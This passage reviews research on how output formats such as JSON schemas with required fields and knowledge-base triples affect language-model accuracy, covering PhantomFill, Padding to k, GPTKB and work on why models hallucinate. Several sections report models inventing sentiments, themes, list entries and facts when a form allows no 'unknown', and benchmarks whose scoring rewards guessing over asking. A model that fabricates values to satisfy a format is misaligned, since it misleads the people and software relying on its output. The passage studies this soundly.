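Claude Sonnet 4.6's steady performance is also less certain than the main results suggest. When Fan later reran the full JSON schema test, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original run. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic served the model. Sonnet's scores with prose and the simpler schemas stayed stable, so whatever changed lowered only its full-schema scores.

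### Answering first and formatting second

If a model reasons less well in a structured format such as JSON, it can answer in prose first and then convert the answer. Tam and colleagues tested this in 2024 and found that most models did almost as well as when they answered only in prose. Llama 3 8B did slightly worse because it made mistakes in the conversion.

Lee and colleagues split the task into two requests. The first contained only the problem, and the second gave the model its own prose answer and asked for it in the required format. Compared with doing everything in one reply, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. In many cases the final answers were also more accurate than the prose answers, so the second request must sometimes do more than undo the harm from the format. It may make the model give a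 definite answer where its prose was unclear.

The conversion can also go wrong. Qwen3 8B scored 63.1% on the logic puzzles in prose. When Lee and colleagues asked it to convert its answers to LaTeX, giving it the format's rules but no examples, its score fell by 36 points. When they gave it examples instead of the rules, its score rose by 4.5 points.

Hidden reasoning before the answer works in a similar way. Switching it on significantly improved accuracy in 43 of the 72 comparisons and lowered it in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points overall. Less than 3% of the sentences in this reasoning mentioned the format, so the models were mostly working on the problem. Models that reason by default may therefore lose less accuracy when they must follow a format than they would without reasoning.

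Fan told the models to think in prose and then write the JSON, all in a single reply. Haiku scored 82.0%, compared with 54.3% when it did both at once and 89.0% in prose. GPT-4o mini scored 56.7%, compared with 37.4% and 59.6%. Haiku probably improved partly because it could reach an answer before hitting the token limit. That can't explain GPT-4o mini's improvement, because its answers had not reached the limit.

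Making two requests roughly doubles the number of tokens. Letting the model write freely and blocking tokens only once it reaches the final answer uses fewer tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes this method, which added fewer than 15 tokens to each answer in experiments by Nguyen and colleagues.

### The missing test of factual recall

These experiments mostly measure reasoning. GPQA-Diamond is the most knowledge-heavy of the reasoning benchmarks in *The Format Tax*, and it had far fewer significant results than the others. The average changes in this table come from the published scores of the six open-weight models:

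| Benchmark | Number of questions | Average change from prose, in points | Significant comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | −7 | 41 of 48 |
| ZebraLogic | 500 | −4 | 28 of 48 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | −4 | 7 of 48 |

The average loss on GPQA was about the same as on ZebraLogic, though GPQA had only seven significant results and ZebraLogic had four times as many. GPQA has fewer than half as many questions, so the same loss is harder to distinguish from chance. The small number of significant results therefore does not show that the format barely affects questions requiring knowledge. GPQA questions also require reasoning, and the loss could come from that part of the task.

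Fan's results on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, were mixed. With the full JSON schema, Haiku gained 15 points on law but lost 13 on physics, where the questions require calculations in sequence. Across law, physics and philosophy combined, GPT-4o lost 10.7 points and GPT-4o mini lost 19.3. Fan ran this test only once, and the results don't show whether a model failed to recall a legal or scientific fact or failed to apply it.

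Another limitation of multiple-choice tests is that the prompt contains the correct answer. In DDXPlus, for instance, a model only has to recognise the right disease, whereas to write a table from memory it has to produce every value itself. Schall and de Melo (2025) compared 11 models in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* and found that those trained to follow instructions often did worse under constrained decoding when they had to generate text, but stayed stable on classification. The models without such training often improved.

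*Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compares one-word replies in prose with replies in data formats, using requests that require no reasoning, such as "Name a tree." In the structured replies, the models chose common answers slightly more often. The average surprisal, which is higher for more unusual answers, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Only six of the 44 models changed significantly when tested individually.

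Any tree is a correct answer to that request, so the study can't show whether the format causes errors. It does show that a format can change what some models write even when there is nothing to work out. If factual questions led to the same shift towards common answers, a model might more often give a well-known wrong answer instead of an obscure right one.

No one appears to have published a direct test in which the same model answers simple factual questions, such as those in SimpleQA, in both prose and JSON. The *ListQA* results suggest that the layout itself adds little difficulty for a strong model, but only when the model can read the facts from the source page instead of recalling them.

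Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recall even simple facts, so the format might affect recall mainly by leaving no room for reasoning. Most of the models in the RelationalFactQA experiments wrote their tables without reasoning first, so they may have missed some facts they could have recalled after a few sentences of prose.

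## Forms that leave no room for "unknown": PhantomFill

*PhantomFill* (Usman, July 2026) tested the forced-answer explanation by asking 13 models questions that could not be answered from their input. When responding in prose, GPT-5.5 nearly always said it could not answer, but it invented an answer every time the schema required one. Most of the other models also invented answers in prose, so the effect of the schema is much less clear for them.

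### A post with no visible replies

One item is a social media post that shows 12,400 likes and 870 replies but not the text of any reply. The model has to describe how people are reacting. Any claim about their opinions is an invention, because the input contains none. Usman asked for the answer in three forms:

- *Prose*: the model writes two to four sentences and can simply say that it has no replies to go on.
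- *JSON with escape values*: the model fills in fields such as the overall sentiment, the main themes and a representative reaction. It can enter "insufficient_evidence" for the sentiment and null for the others.
- *JSON with required fields*: the model must choose a sentiment from a closed list, give a minimum number of themes and supply a representative quotation.

GPT-5.5 declined to describe the reaction in prose, but when it had to fill in required fields, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had not been given.

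The study used 40 posts about health, city policy, finance, parenting and consumer products. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model invented an answer, starting with the models that did so least often in prose:

| Model | Weights | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 2 | 0 | 100 |
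| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Open | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | Open | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Open | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | Open | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | Open | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Open | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Open | 100 | 100 | 100 |
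| Qwen3.5 2B | Open | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Ten of the 13 models reached 100% with required fields, but this mostly measures whether they followed the format. No option in the closed list was true, so a model that filled in the form as instructed had to invent something.

Even without a form, the nine open models invented answers in 91% of prose trials on average, so required fields could add at most nine points. GPT-5.5 invented an answer in one of 40 prose trials and in all 40 trials with required fields. No other model changed nearly as much, although Gemma 4 E4B rose from 65% to 100%.

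Forms like this are common in working software. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide tells developers to mark every field as required, though they can allow null as a value. It warns that a model's attempt to follow the schema "can result in hallucinations" when the input is unrelated to the schema. *Optional Fields*, a guide from dottxt, the company where Kurt works, gives a similar warning and recommends requiring only the fields an application needs.

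### When models use an escape value

GPT-5.5 used the escape values in every trial, and Opus used them in 91%. Usman writes that all nine open models ignored them, but Gemma 4 26B avoided inventing an answer in 40% of trials and did better with escape values than in prose. The other eight avoided inventing one in at most 8% of trials.

Haiku invented answers in 58% of trials when the form included escape values, which gave it a way to decline. It invented none when the fields were required, because it refused to fill in the form at all.

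In these trials the prompt only described the schema, so a model could ignore it. Usman therefore reran five of the open models with constrained decoding, which made a prose refusal impossible. In one version, the decoder allowed "insufficient_evidence" or null in the relevant fields, but all five models still invented an answer in every trial. In 200 trials, they never used either value for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction, and they used one only 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy.

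Usman interprets this as selective, with the models declining only where doing so loses nothing because the other fields already contain an answer. A simpler explanation is that they rarely detected that the evidence was missing. The same five models had invented answers in 82% to 100% of prose trials, where their output was unrestricted. Constrained decoding can make an escape value available, but a model that assigns "positive" a higher probability will still write "positive".

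Telling models not to guess also had mixed results. An instruction not to infer sentiment cut invented answers in prose from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the task. With required fields, the instruction made no difference to GPT-5.5 or three open models. Phi-4's rate of invented answers fell from 100% to 0%, but it entered null everywhere, which the schema didn't allow. Each model had only ten trials in this test.

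Open models used an escape value more often in a later experiment with real documents. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) tested schemas that set a minimum number of list entries. In one case, the schema required at least three requests from an email that contained only one. Qwen3.5 9B returned the request, a sentence that requested nothing, and the sign-off "Thanks, Alan".

PhantomFill tested eight open models on 558 documents, including emails, receipts, job advertisements and medical case reports. When a document had fewer items than the minimum set for a list, merely showing that minimum in the schema raised the share of lists with too many entries from 34.5% to 55.4%. When the decoder enforced the minimum, the models padded 90.1% of lists. Allowing "N/A" as an entry reduced this to 51.0%, though the prompt also told the models to use "N/A" for missing information, which may have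 contributed to the reduction.

Most of the padding was real text from the document, and about half of the added entries would pass a check for whether they appear in the source. So a form can contain false information even when the model invented none of the words. Adding a line saying that fewer items were acceptable removed the increase on average, but also made the models miss more genuine items.

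### Closed lists and text fields

Usman's second set of items, 20 customer support tickets, shows which fields cause the most trouble. Each ticket gives details such as call length, priority and the number of earlier contacts, but has the note "call audio not transcribed" in place of the customer's words. The required fields are the customer's sentiment, the main complaints and a representative quotation.

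GPT-5.5 never invented an answer in prose or when it had escape values. With required fields, it did so in all 20 trials, but not in every field:

| Required field | Kind of field | Trials with an invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | Closed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List with a minimum number of entries | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quotation | Free text | 0 of 20 |

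GPT-5.5 could write "no quote available" in the quotation field and still satisfy the schema. It could also put disclaimers in the list of complaints, because the entries were text. The closed list of allowed words had no such option, so the model chose a word such as "frustrated", apparently based on the high priority and the three earlier contacts. According to the paper's abstract, GPT-5.5 "quotes customers it never heard", but the detailed results contradict this.

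A form counted toward the overall rate if it contained at least one invented value, so a rate of 100% does not mean that every field was false.

The type of field also affects how easily someone can find the problem later. *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting information from images, instructs models to fill a required field with a default if they can't find the value. The usual default for text is "#", which a reader or a program can recognise. For a closed list without a stated default, the default is the first option, which looks like a real answer.

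Software may also mistake a disclaimer in a text field, such as "no quote available", for a quotation. *A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction* (2026) describes a program for company sustainability reports that searches each reply for 20 patterns of refusal, such as "context does not contain". An explicit null is much simpler to detect. According to dottxt's *Optional vs null*, null means that the model looked for the value and didn't find it, whereas a missing field can mean that nobody asked for it.

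### Breaking the format to avoid inventing an answer

When the social media form had only required fields, Haiku replied in prose in all 40 trials and explained why it could not fill them in honestly. Opus did the same in 39 of 53 trials. On the tickets, Haiku and Sonnet both refused in all 20 trials.

These replies keep false data out of a database, but a program that requires JSON can't read them. It may stop, discard the record or repeat the request, and repeating the request can make the data worse. When a list is too short, some software libraries automatically send the model the schema checker's error message. When Barali and Paudel did this, the share of padded lists from Qwen3.5 9B rose from 10.0% to 69.0%.

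Opus found a better compromise on the tickets by returning valid JSON with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason, though not in the layout Usman had requested. A program still can't store the reply as a normal record, but it can detect the status and send the ticket to a person. Usman suggests that developers train models to reply this way. OpenAI's service already has a separate field for refusals, but its guide describes refusals for safety reasons, not for lack of evidence.

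Only GPT-5.5 with escape values produced no invented answers and no broken formats on the social media posts. This is good evidence for including escape values when the model can use them.

The refusals might not occur in other settings. Usman ran the Claude models and GPT-5.5 through their companies' command-line tools and did not enforce the schema. If constrained decoding had enforced it, Haiku could not have replied in prose and might have invented a sentiment instead. Anthropic's *Define tools* also warns that Haiku models "may infer missing parameters" when they fill in a function's inputs, and recommends Opus for ambiguous requests because Opus asks for clarification.

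### Did only the format change?

Usman argues that the format must cause any difference between the three versions because the input and the question stay the same. But the schema also requires the model to give more information. It must supply a sentiment, several themes and a quotation, while a model answering in prose can just say that it has no replies to judge. A fairer prose version would require the same information and tell the model to choose one of the listed sentiments.

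The scoring also differs, because a language model judged the prose while a program checked the JSON fields. The judge agreed with a second judge in 93% of cases, so scoring errors can't explain a change from 2% to 100%, but they could explain some of the smaller differences.

Comparing the two JSON versions avoids most of these problems, because the requested information and the scoring program are the same in both. GPT-5.5's rate of invention rose from 0% to 100% when Usman removed the escape values, so neither the extra fields nor JSON itself can explain it. The escape values may have helped partly by reminding the model that evidence could be missing, but GPT-5.5 hardly needed the reminder, since it had declined in nearly every prose trial without one.

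GPT-5.5 had to produce valid JSON in both versions but made errors in only one, so the errors came from the requirement to answer, not from the effort of writing the structure.

Requirements in ordinary prose can have a similar effect. Barali and Paudel found that asking for "up to" a certain number of items raised the share of lists with too many entries from 34.5% to 42.7%, even though that wording allows a shorter list. They also cite an experiment in which the prompt told four GPT and Claude models how many errors a language learner's text contained. When the stated number rose from two below the true count to two above it, the number of errors the models reported rose by 82% to 94% of that increase.

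### Small samples and two kinds of document

With 40 trials, the 95% confidence interval is 91% to 100% for a rate of 100%, and 0% to 13% for GPT-5.5's rate in prose. The difference is much too large to be due to chance. But Usman generated the posts from templates, so the 40 trials are less varied than 40 unrelated documents would be. The results also cover only English and two situations.

Sonnet invented a crowd's opinion in 90% of trials with required fields but never invented a customer's. Usman suggests that safety training may discourage models from attributing made-up statements to an individual more than from summarising a crowd's opinion. But the social media schema also has a field for a quotation, so the difference can't come only from whether the form includes one.

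Another possible reason is that the tickets indicate what is missing, while the posts just leave out the replies. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models are poor at noticing that part of a text is missing and do much better when a placeholder marks the gap. Adding "reply text not available" to the posts would test whether this explains Sonnet's results.

The same kind of failure has occurred in a deployed travel assistant. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (2026) describes a search for flights from London to Rome that never ran because of a software fault. When the user asked for flights under 10,800 points, the model returned valid JSON that included flight BA234 for 10,000 points. Neither the flight nor the price was in the airline data that the search should have returned. The model might have invented a flight in prose too, so this case can't show that the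 format was the cause.

### Why training might favour an invented answer

Usman hypothesizes that companies train models to follow schemas as a strict rule and to admit ignorance only as a preference, so models follow the schema when the two conflict. The study did not examine how any model was trained. Claude Haiku refused the social media form every time, while the larger Claude Sonnet usually filled it in, which suggests that size alone doesn't determine the outcome.

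*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general explanation. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a chance $p$ of guessing correctly therefore gains $p$ points on average by guessing and none by declining to answer. Developers who select models by their test scores will tend to favour those that guess.

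A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs $L$ points, the average score for a guess is

$$p-L(1-p),$$

which is above zero only when $p>L/(1+L)$. With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of three points, the threshold is 75%.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the same researchers measured the conflict between accuracy and honesty on SimpleQA. They had GPT-5 answer each question twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. This reduced its wrong answers from about 44% to 14%, but also its right answers from 49% to 42%, so a ranking by accuracy alone would score it lower.

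Operating a program is closer to filling in a form, because the model must supply the right inputs. In *Asking Earns Nothing*, Liu and Han (2026) studied the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests this skill. In some tasks, the user leaves out a necessary value, such as which stock to buy. According to the test's description, the model should ask for it, but the scoring software skips that step, so asking earns no credit and guessing brings no immediate penalty.

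Liu and Han added a line telling GPT-5.4 to act without asking. On the tasks with a missing value, it acted anyway in 22.8% of cases, up from 11.4%. Its official score rose from 31.5% to 45.0%. Most of the gain came from other steps, where an unnecessary question makes the model fail, but a developer choosing by score would still pick the version that guesses more.

Training can also reward models for declining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. However, a schema can still prevent a model that has learned to decline from doing so. GPT-5.5 declined reliably in prose and in JSON with escape values, but the required form gave it no way to decline.

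### The cost of offering "unknown"

An escape value can also lead a model to withhold an answer it could have given. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models logic problems whose correct answer was always "True" or "False", first with only those two options and then with "Unknown" added. The models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points.

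When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option and repeated the questions that the models had declined, the models answered about 66% correctly. Guessing would get 50%. If the models could solve a share $k$ of these questions and guessed on the rest, then $k+(1-k)/2=0.66$, which gives $k=0.32$. So they could probably solve about a third of the questions they had declined, and "Unknown" was a reasonable answer to the others.

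The escape option had little effect on multiple-choice questions, including tests of medical and general academic knowledge. Adding it to factual fields may therefore do little harm, but Usman's published controls don't measure this. When the tickets included a transcript, all four closed models filled in every required field correctly. That form had no escape values, so the result can't show whether the models would have used them unnecessarily.

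### From missing text to missing knowledge

In PhantomFill, a model can detect that information is missing by reading the input carefully, because the ticket contains no replies. When a model writes a table from memory, the prompt doesn't show which facts the model lacks. It has to assess whether the figure it recalls for Maricopa County is reliable, and it may be worse at that than at detecting missing replies. Applying Usman's results to recalled facts is therefore an inference.

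Some evidence supports it. Barali and Paudel cite a 2024 experiment in which models had to list 25 facts from memory about subjects for which at most ten existed. The lists began with correct facts, continued with invented ones and ended in repetition. However, the models were asked for more facts than existed, which differs from being asked for a real fact they didn't know.

Kalai and colleagues also show that gaps in memory are unavoidable for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. Under their assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model with only its initial training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model to decline to answer, but it can't decline when a form requires it to fill in the field.

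The prompts for RelationalFactQA and WikiTabGen did not offer a way to leave a cell blank, so forced answers may account for some of the wrong values in both. Researchers could measure this by generating the same tables again with null allowed in every cell except the key, then asking the model separately for each value it left blank. Its answers would distinguish the blanks that prevented an error from those that left out a fact the model could recall.

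## Writing out a model's knowledge as a database: GPTKB

In the experiments so far, researchers chose which facts a model had to supply. According to the coverage explanation, that choice matters because a table can require facts that short tests rarely include. The GPTKB researchers, most of them at TU Dresden, instead have a model name the subjects itself and generate statements about each one, which they collect in a database of millions of statements. About three quarters of the statements in their 2025 database were true. They report more than 90% for the 2026 version, but most of that increase comes from a change in how they judged the statements.

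### Starting from one engineer

GPTKB stores each fact as a triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT". A triple holds the same information as one table cell: the subject identifies the row, the relation names the column, and the object is the value. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, describe how the database grows:

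1. The software gives the model one subject and asks for all the facts it knows, as triples. The first subject is Bush, an American engineer.
2. The model separates objects that are named things, such as people and places, from plain values such as dates.
3. The software adds the named things it has not met before to a queue.
4. It takes the next subject from the queue and repeats the process.

The queue contains the Boston Tea Party and *The New Republic* within three steps of Bush. The software later merges relations that appear to mean the same thing, such as "isA" and "instanceOf".

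The prompt suggests 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and as few as five or ten for others. It also tells the model to return an empty list for a subject it doesn't know. In the first full run, GPT-4o mini received 5.8 million subjects and returned facts about half of them.

Hu and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks have an "availability bias" because they cover only the knowledge their designers thought of testing. GPT-4o mini generated 24,000 triples about people's hobbies and 342,000 about historical significance. Wikidata, a large volunteer-edited database, has no relation for either. About 63% of the model's subjects were also missing from Wikidata, so a test drawn from Wikidata would not cover them.

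The crawl has its own biases. It reaches only what the model mentions in reply to English prompts, and in the later version built from GPT-4.1, 31.5% of recorded nationalities are American. The model also selects which facts to give, so it can name Maricopa County's state and omit its area, while a table with an area column requires the area too. GPTKB therefore measures accuracy on facts the model selects, which may be easier to get right than the facts a user needs.

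### Three quarters true

In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the process with GPT-4.1. They collected 100 million triples about 6.1 million subjects in 18 days for $14,136. They then drew 1,000 triples at random, searched the web for each, and had a language model compare each triple with its search results. The model marked 75.5% as true, 5.0% as plausible and 19.5% as false. In a manual check of 100 triples, 75% were true and 14% false. The rest were undecidable, mostly because part of the triple made no sense.

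Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, contrast the 75% with GPT-4.1's score of 90.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They conclude that the model's factual accuracy is lower than common benchmarks suggest. But MMLU prompts include the right answer among the options, and many of the questions require reasoning as well as facts. Some short tests are harder, and even the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored below 75% on SimpleQA Verified. The comparison shows that a score on one set of questions is a poor guide to accuracy on other facts, but it can't show that writing facts as triples makes them less accurate.

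Accuracy also varied by subject matter, from 75.7% for locations to 67.5% for sports. Politics had the highest share of false triples, at 27.3%.

To see what kinds of error the database contains, Ghosh and colleagues checked random triples by hand until they had 50 that they could not verify:

| Problem | Number of triples | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 32 | William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district |
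| Subject that is invented, ambiguous or very obscure | 9 | A British Army officer named John Stewart who died in 1811 |
| Relation that makes no sense | 9 | A television series whose "method" is its catalogue number in a film database |

If about a quarter of all triples are unverifiable, wrong objects make up roughly 16% of the database and senseless relations another 4% or 5%. In the triples with wrong objects, as with the wrong area for Maricopa County, the subject is real and only the value is wrong. Ghosh and colleagues did not ask GPT-4.1 about those 32 facts separately, so it may be able to give some of them correctly when asked alone. The senseless relations probably arose after the model had answered, when the software merged relations that don't mean the same thing.

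### Asking for the missing half of a marriage

Ghosh and colleagues separately checked for another kind of gap, missing reverse triples. If one person is another's spouse, the reverse is also true, so a complete database would contain both triples. In GPTKB v1.5, only 16% of spouse triples and 23% of sibling triples have their counterpart.

The researchers took 100 spouse triples that lacked the reverse triple and asked GPT-4.1 for each missing one. It gave the right name in 9% of cases, returned nothing in 13%, and invented an answer in the rest. If the crawl had lost these facts because the model had to write many triples at once, asking for each one separately should have recovered most of them. The result is therefore evidence against the composition explanation for this kind of gap.

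These failures don't prove that GPT-4.1 never learned about the marriages, since it had stated each one from the other spouse's side. Ghosh and colleagues interpret them as an inability to judge symmetry, but they could equally be failures to recall a fact in its harder direction, like those *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports. Some of the original 100 triples were probably false, and those would have no correct counterpart.

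### Why obscure subjects looked no less accurate

Subjects found later in the crawl tend to be more obscure, and a smaller share of them appear in Wikidata. Ghosh and colleagues sampled 100 triples at each distance from Bush and found no significant fall in accuracy as distance increased. This seems to contradict both the coverage explanation and the WikiTabGen finding that models generally did better on tables from popular pages.

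The two results are compatible if models say less about obscure subjects instead of saying more that is wrong. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, provide the evidence. They gave the GPTKB prompt to 20 models and measured the precision and recall of the triples against Wikipedia articles and web pages about each subject. For GPT-5.4, they also compared subjects by popularity, measured by the number of statements in Wikidata:

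| Wikidata statements about the subject | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 75.7% | 24.2% |
| 20 to 49 | 74.5% | 28.5% |
| 50 or more | 79.2% | 38.7% |

GPT-5.4's precision was only slightly lower for the least popular subjects, but its recall was much lower. Checking the accuracy of the facts in a database would miss most of that difference, but a table about the same subjects would show it, because each fact the model left out would become a blank cell or a guess.

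DeepSeek V3.2's precision fell from 63.0% for the most popular group to 51.2% for the least popular. In the first GPTKB, built from GPT-4o mini, accuracy declined with distance from the starting point.

Across all subjects, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, at 34.9%, with 64.0% precision, while GPT-5 Nano had 8.9% recall and 92.8% precision. These recall figures understate what the models know, because the reference texts yield about 110 facts per subject, many of them from noisy web snippets, and the prompt doesn't ask for any of those facts in particular.

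A model may also omit a fact that it could have given. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) describes the content of such a database as a lower bound on what the model holds. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini about Bush 100 times, 52 of the replies contained about 21 triples each and another 32 contained about 38. The number of triples a model produces about a subject thus depends partly on chance.

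It also depends on reasoning, at least for Claude Opus 4.6. When Giordano and Razniewski raised its reasoning effort from low to high, its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, and the number of subjects for which it returned nothing fell from 90 to 15 out of 500. Its precision fell from 85.3% to 76.9%. The total number of triples rose from 5,502 to 11,658, and roughly 70% of the additional ones were right. At low effort, Opus had therefore left out many facts it could give, though these were less reliable than the ones it included. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed little with reasoning effort.

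### Fixed relations and invented subjects

A database usually has a fixed set of columns, but the GPTKB prompt lets the model choose the relations. Giordano and Razniewski tested the effect of restricting models to a list of relations from Schema.org, a standard vocabulary for describing things on web pages. With the list, GPT-5.4's precision rose from about 71% to 83.9%, and its recall fell from about 25% to 11.7%.

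So a fixed layout doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate. The list limited which facts GPT-5.4 could give, but it didn't require the model to fill in every relation for every subject. PhantomFill suggests that a required field would have a very different effect.

Models still invent some facts when they are allowed to decline. Giordano and Razniewski made up 100 subjects, including an "International Airport of Andorra" and the "Gulf of Varennes". They told the models to return nothing for unknown subjects, but GPT-5.4 wrote 213 triples about 22 of the made-up subjects, and Llama 4 Scout wrote triples about 91.

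### What changed in version 2.0

GPTKB v1.5 identifies subjects by name, so the city of Munich and the 2005 film *Munich* share one entry, while one place with two names can have two entries. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) redesigns the process to fix this. In GPTKB 2.0, each subject has its own identifier and a one-sentence description, and prompts for facts about the subject include that description.

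Whenever a triple mentions a named thing, a model compares it with up to five similar entries. It links the mention to one of them, creates a new entry, or marks the match as uncertain. Each new entry gets a description and is checked again against existing entries with the same name. GPT-5.1 supplies the facts and descriptions, and the cheaper GPT-5 mini does the matching.

The result has 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million subjects. The matching brings the count of eurozone members much closer to the real number, 21. A version of the database that relies on names alone returns 365 members, and GPTKB 2.0 returns 30. A database can therefore give a badly wrong count even when most of its individual facts are true.

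One of the researchers checked 200 triples from GPTKB 2.0 and marked 94.5% as true and 2.0% as false. A second researcher checked half of them and marked 90% of those as true. A language model that could search the web checked 1,000 triples and marked 92.8% as true.

### How much of the rise comes from the judging?

Both checks gave the judge the subject's description as well as the triple. When Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026), in *GPTKB 2.0*, withheld the descriptions from the automatic judge, the share of true triples fell to 80.0%. The database was the same, so the whole difference comes from the judging. A test with GPT-5.1 before the main run gives a comparable figure for human judges without descriptions:

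| Facts from | Judge | Description shown | Sample | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (v1.5) | Automatic | No | 1,000 | 75.5% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4.1 (v1.5) | Human | No | 100 | 75% | 14% |
| GPT-5.1 (2.0) | Automatic | No | 1,000 | 80.0% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.1 (early test) | Human | No | 200 | 83.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.1 (2.0) | Automatic | Yes | 1,000 | 92.8% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.1 (2.0) | Human | Yes | 200 | 94.5% | 2.0% |

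Accuracy rose by 17.3 points between the two versions according to the automatic figures, but 12.8 of those points appear only when the judge sees the description. The human figures show a rise of 19.5 points, of which 11 come with the description. The change in judging thus accounts for between 56% and 74% of the improvement. The better model and the new method together account for the other 4.5 to 8.5 points, and the human estimate of 8.5 could be due to chance, given the two sample sizes.

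It is harder to say which way of judging is right. "Munich, release year, 2005" is true of the film but makes no sense for the city, so a judge who sees only the name may look up the city and reject a correct triple. The 80.0% is therefore probably too low. But GPT-5.1 wrote the descriptions as well as the facts. If it describes a minor politician wrongly and then lists facts that match the description, a judge who sees the description may be too willing to accept them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Checking the description first, against sources the model did not write, would remove much of the risk.

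Users of the database see the descriptions, so the higher figures are closer to what they would experience. Copying the triples into a table with only a name column would remove that context and make some correct facts ambiguous.

The share of triples marked false depends even more on the judge. Hu and colleagues compared three language models as judges of triples from GPTKB 2.0, apparently without descriptions. All three marked between 76.2% and 83.9% of the triples as true. Llama 4 Scout, which used fixed search queries, marked 19.9% as false. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote their own queries, marked only 1.7% and 1.4% as false and put most of the doubtful triples under "plausible".

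The automatic check of version 1.5 also used a Llama model with fixed queries, and it classified almost the same share of triples as false, 19.5%. The apparent fall from 19.5% to 0.5% is therefore largely due to the change of judge. Some of the earlier errors were real, however, since the manual check of version 1.5 also found 14% of triples to be false.

### Better model or better method?

No one has run the new method with GPT-4.1 or the old one with GPT-5.1, so no one can say with confidence how much of the remaining improvement came from the method and how much from the model. Judging by the audit, senseless relations made up perhaps 4% or 5% of version 1.5. The new process compares each relation with existing ones in context, which should avoid many of these errors. That alone could account for most of the improvement measured by the automatic figures.

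Accuracy differs greatly between models of very different sizes. When the original method was run on 20,000 subjects per model, web searches confirmed 38% of the triples from GPT-4o mini, 69% from Llama 3.1 70B and 78% from GPT-4o. Successive large models from one company differ less. Giordano and Razniewski gave the same prompt to nine OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.5, and the models' precision stayed between 75% and 88%. Recall varied much more and was sometimes lower in newer models than in older ones.

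Choosing the model with the highest precision can also leave the database with far fewer facts. In the early test for GPTKB 2.0, 86.5% of GPT-5 Nano's triples were true, compared with 83.5% of GPT-5.1's. But GPT-5 Nano typically gave eight facts per subject and GPT-5.1 gave 47, so Hu and colleagues chose GPT-5.1.

### The same crawl written as articles

If the triple format caused many of the errors, a crawl that produced prose should be more accurate. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) ran such a crawl for *LLMpedia*, again starting from Vannevar Bush. GPT-5 mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, and the links in each article supplied the next subjects. Another model extracted up to ten claims from an article and compared them with Wikipedia.

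For subjects that have a Wikipedia article, 68.4% of the claims were supported, 1.2% were contradicted, and the other 30.5% could not be confirmed or refuted from Wikipedia. In the early test for GPTKB 2.0, 70.5% of the triples from the same model were true. The two studies used different subjects, evidence and judges, so the similar percentages may be a coincidence. Still, they don't suggest that GPT-5 mini is much less accurate in triples than in prose.

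Some of the unsettled claims are correct, because a Wikipedia article can omit true details. But they show how a model can score well on popular questions even though much of what it writes has never been tested.

### Getting complete entries from a smaller model

The shared task at the 2026 workshop on Automated Knowledge Base Construction (AKBC) specifies which facts a model must provide instead of leaving the selection to the model. Each item names a subject and one of six relations, such as the countries that border a country or the city where a person died. The system must return every correct object as a JSON list. Some lists should be empty, such as when a country has no land borders or a person is still alive. The rules forbid outside sources and additional training, and limit models to 32 billion parameters.

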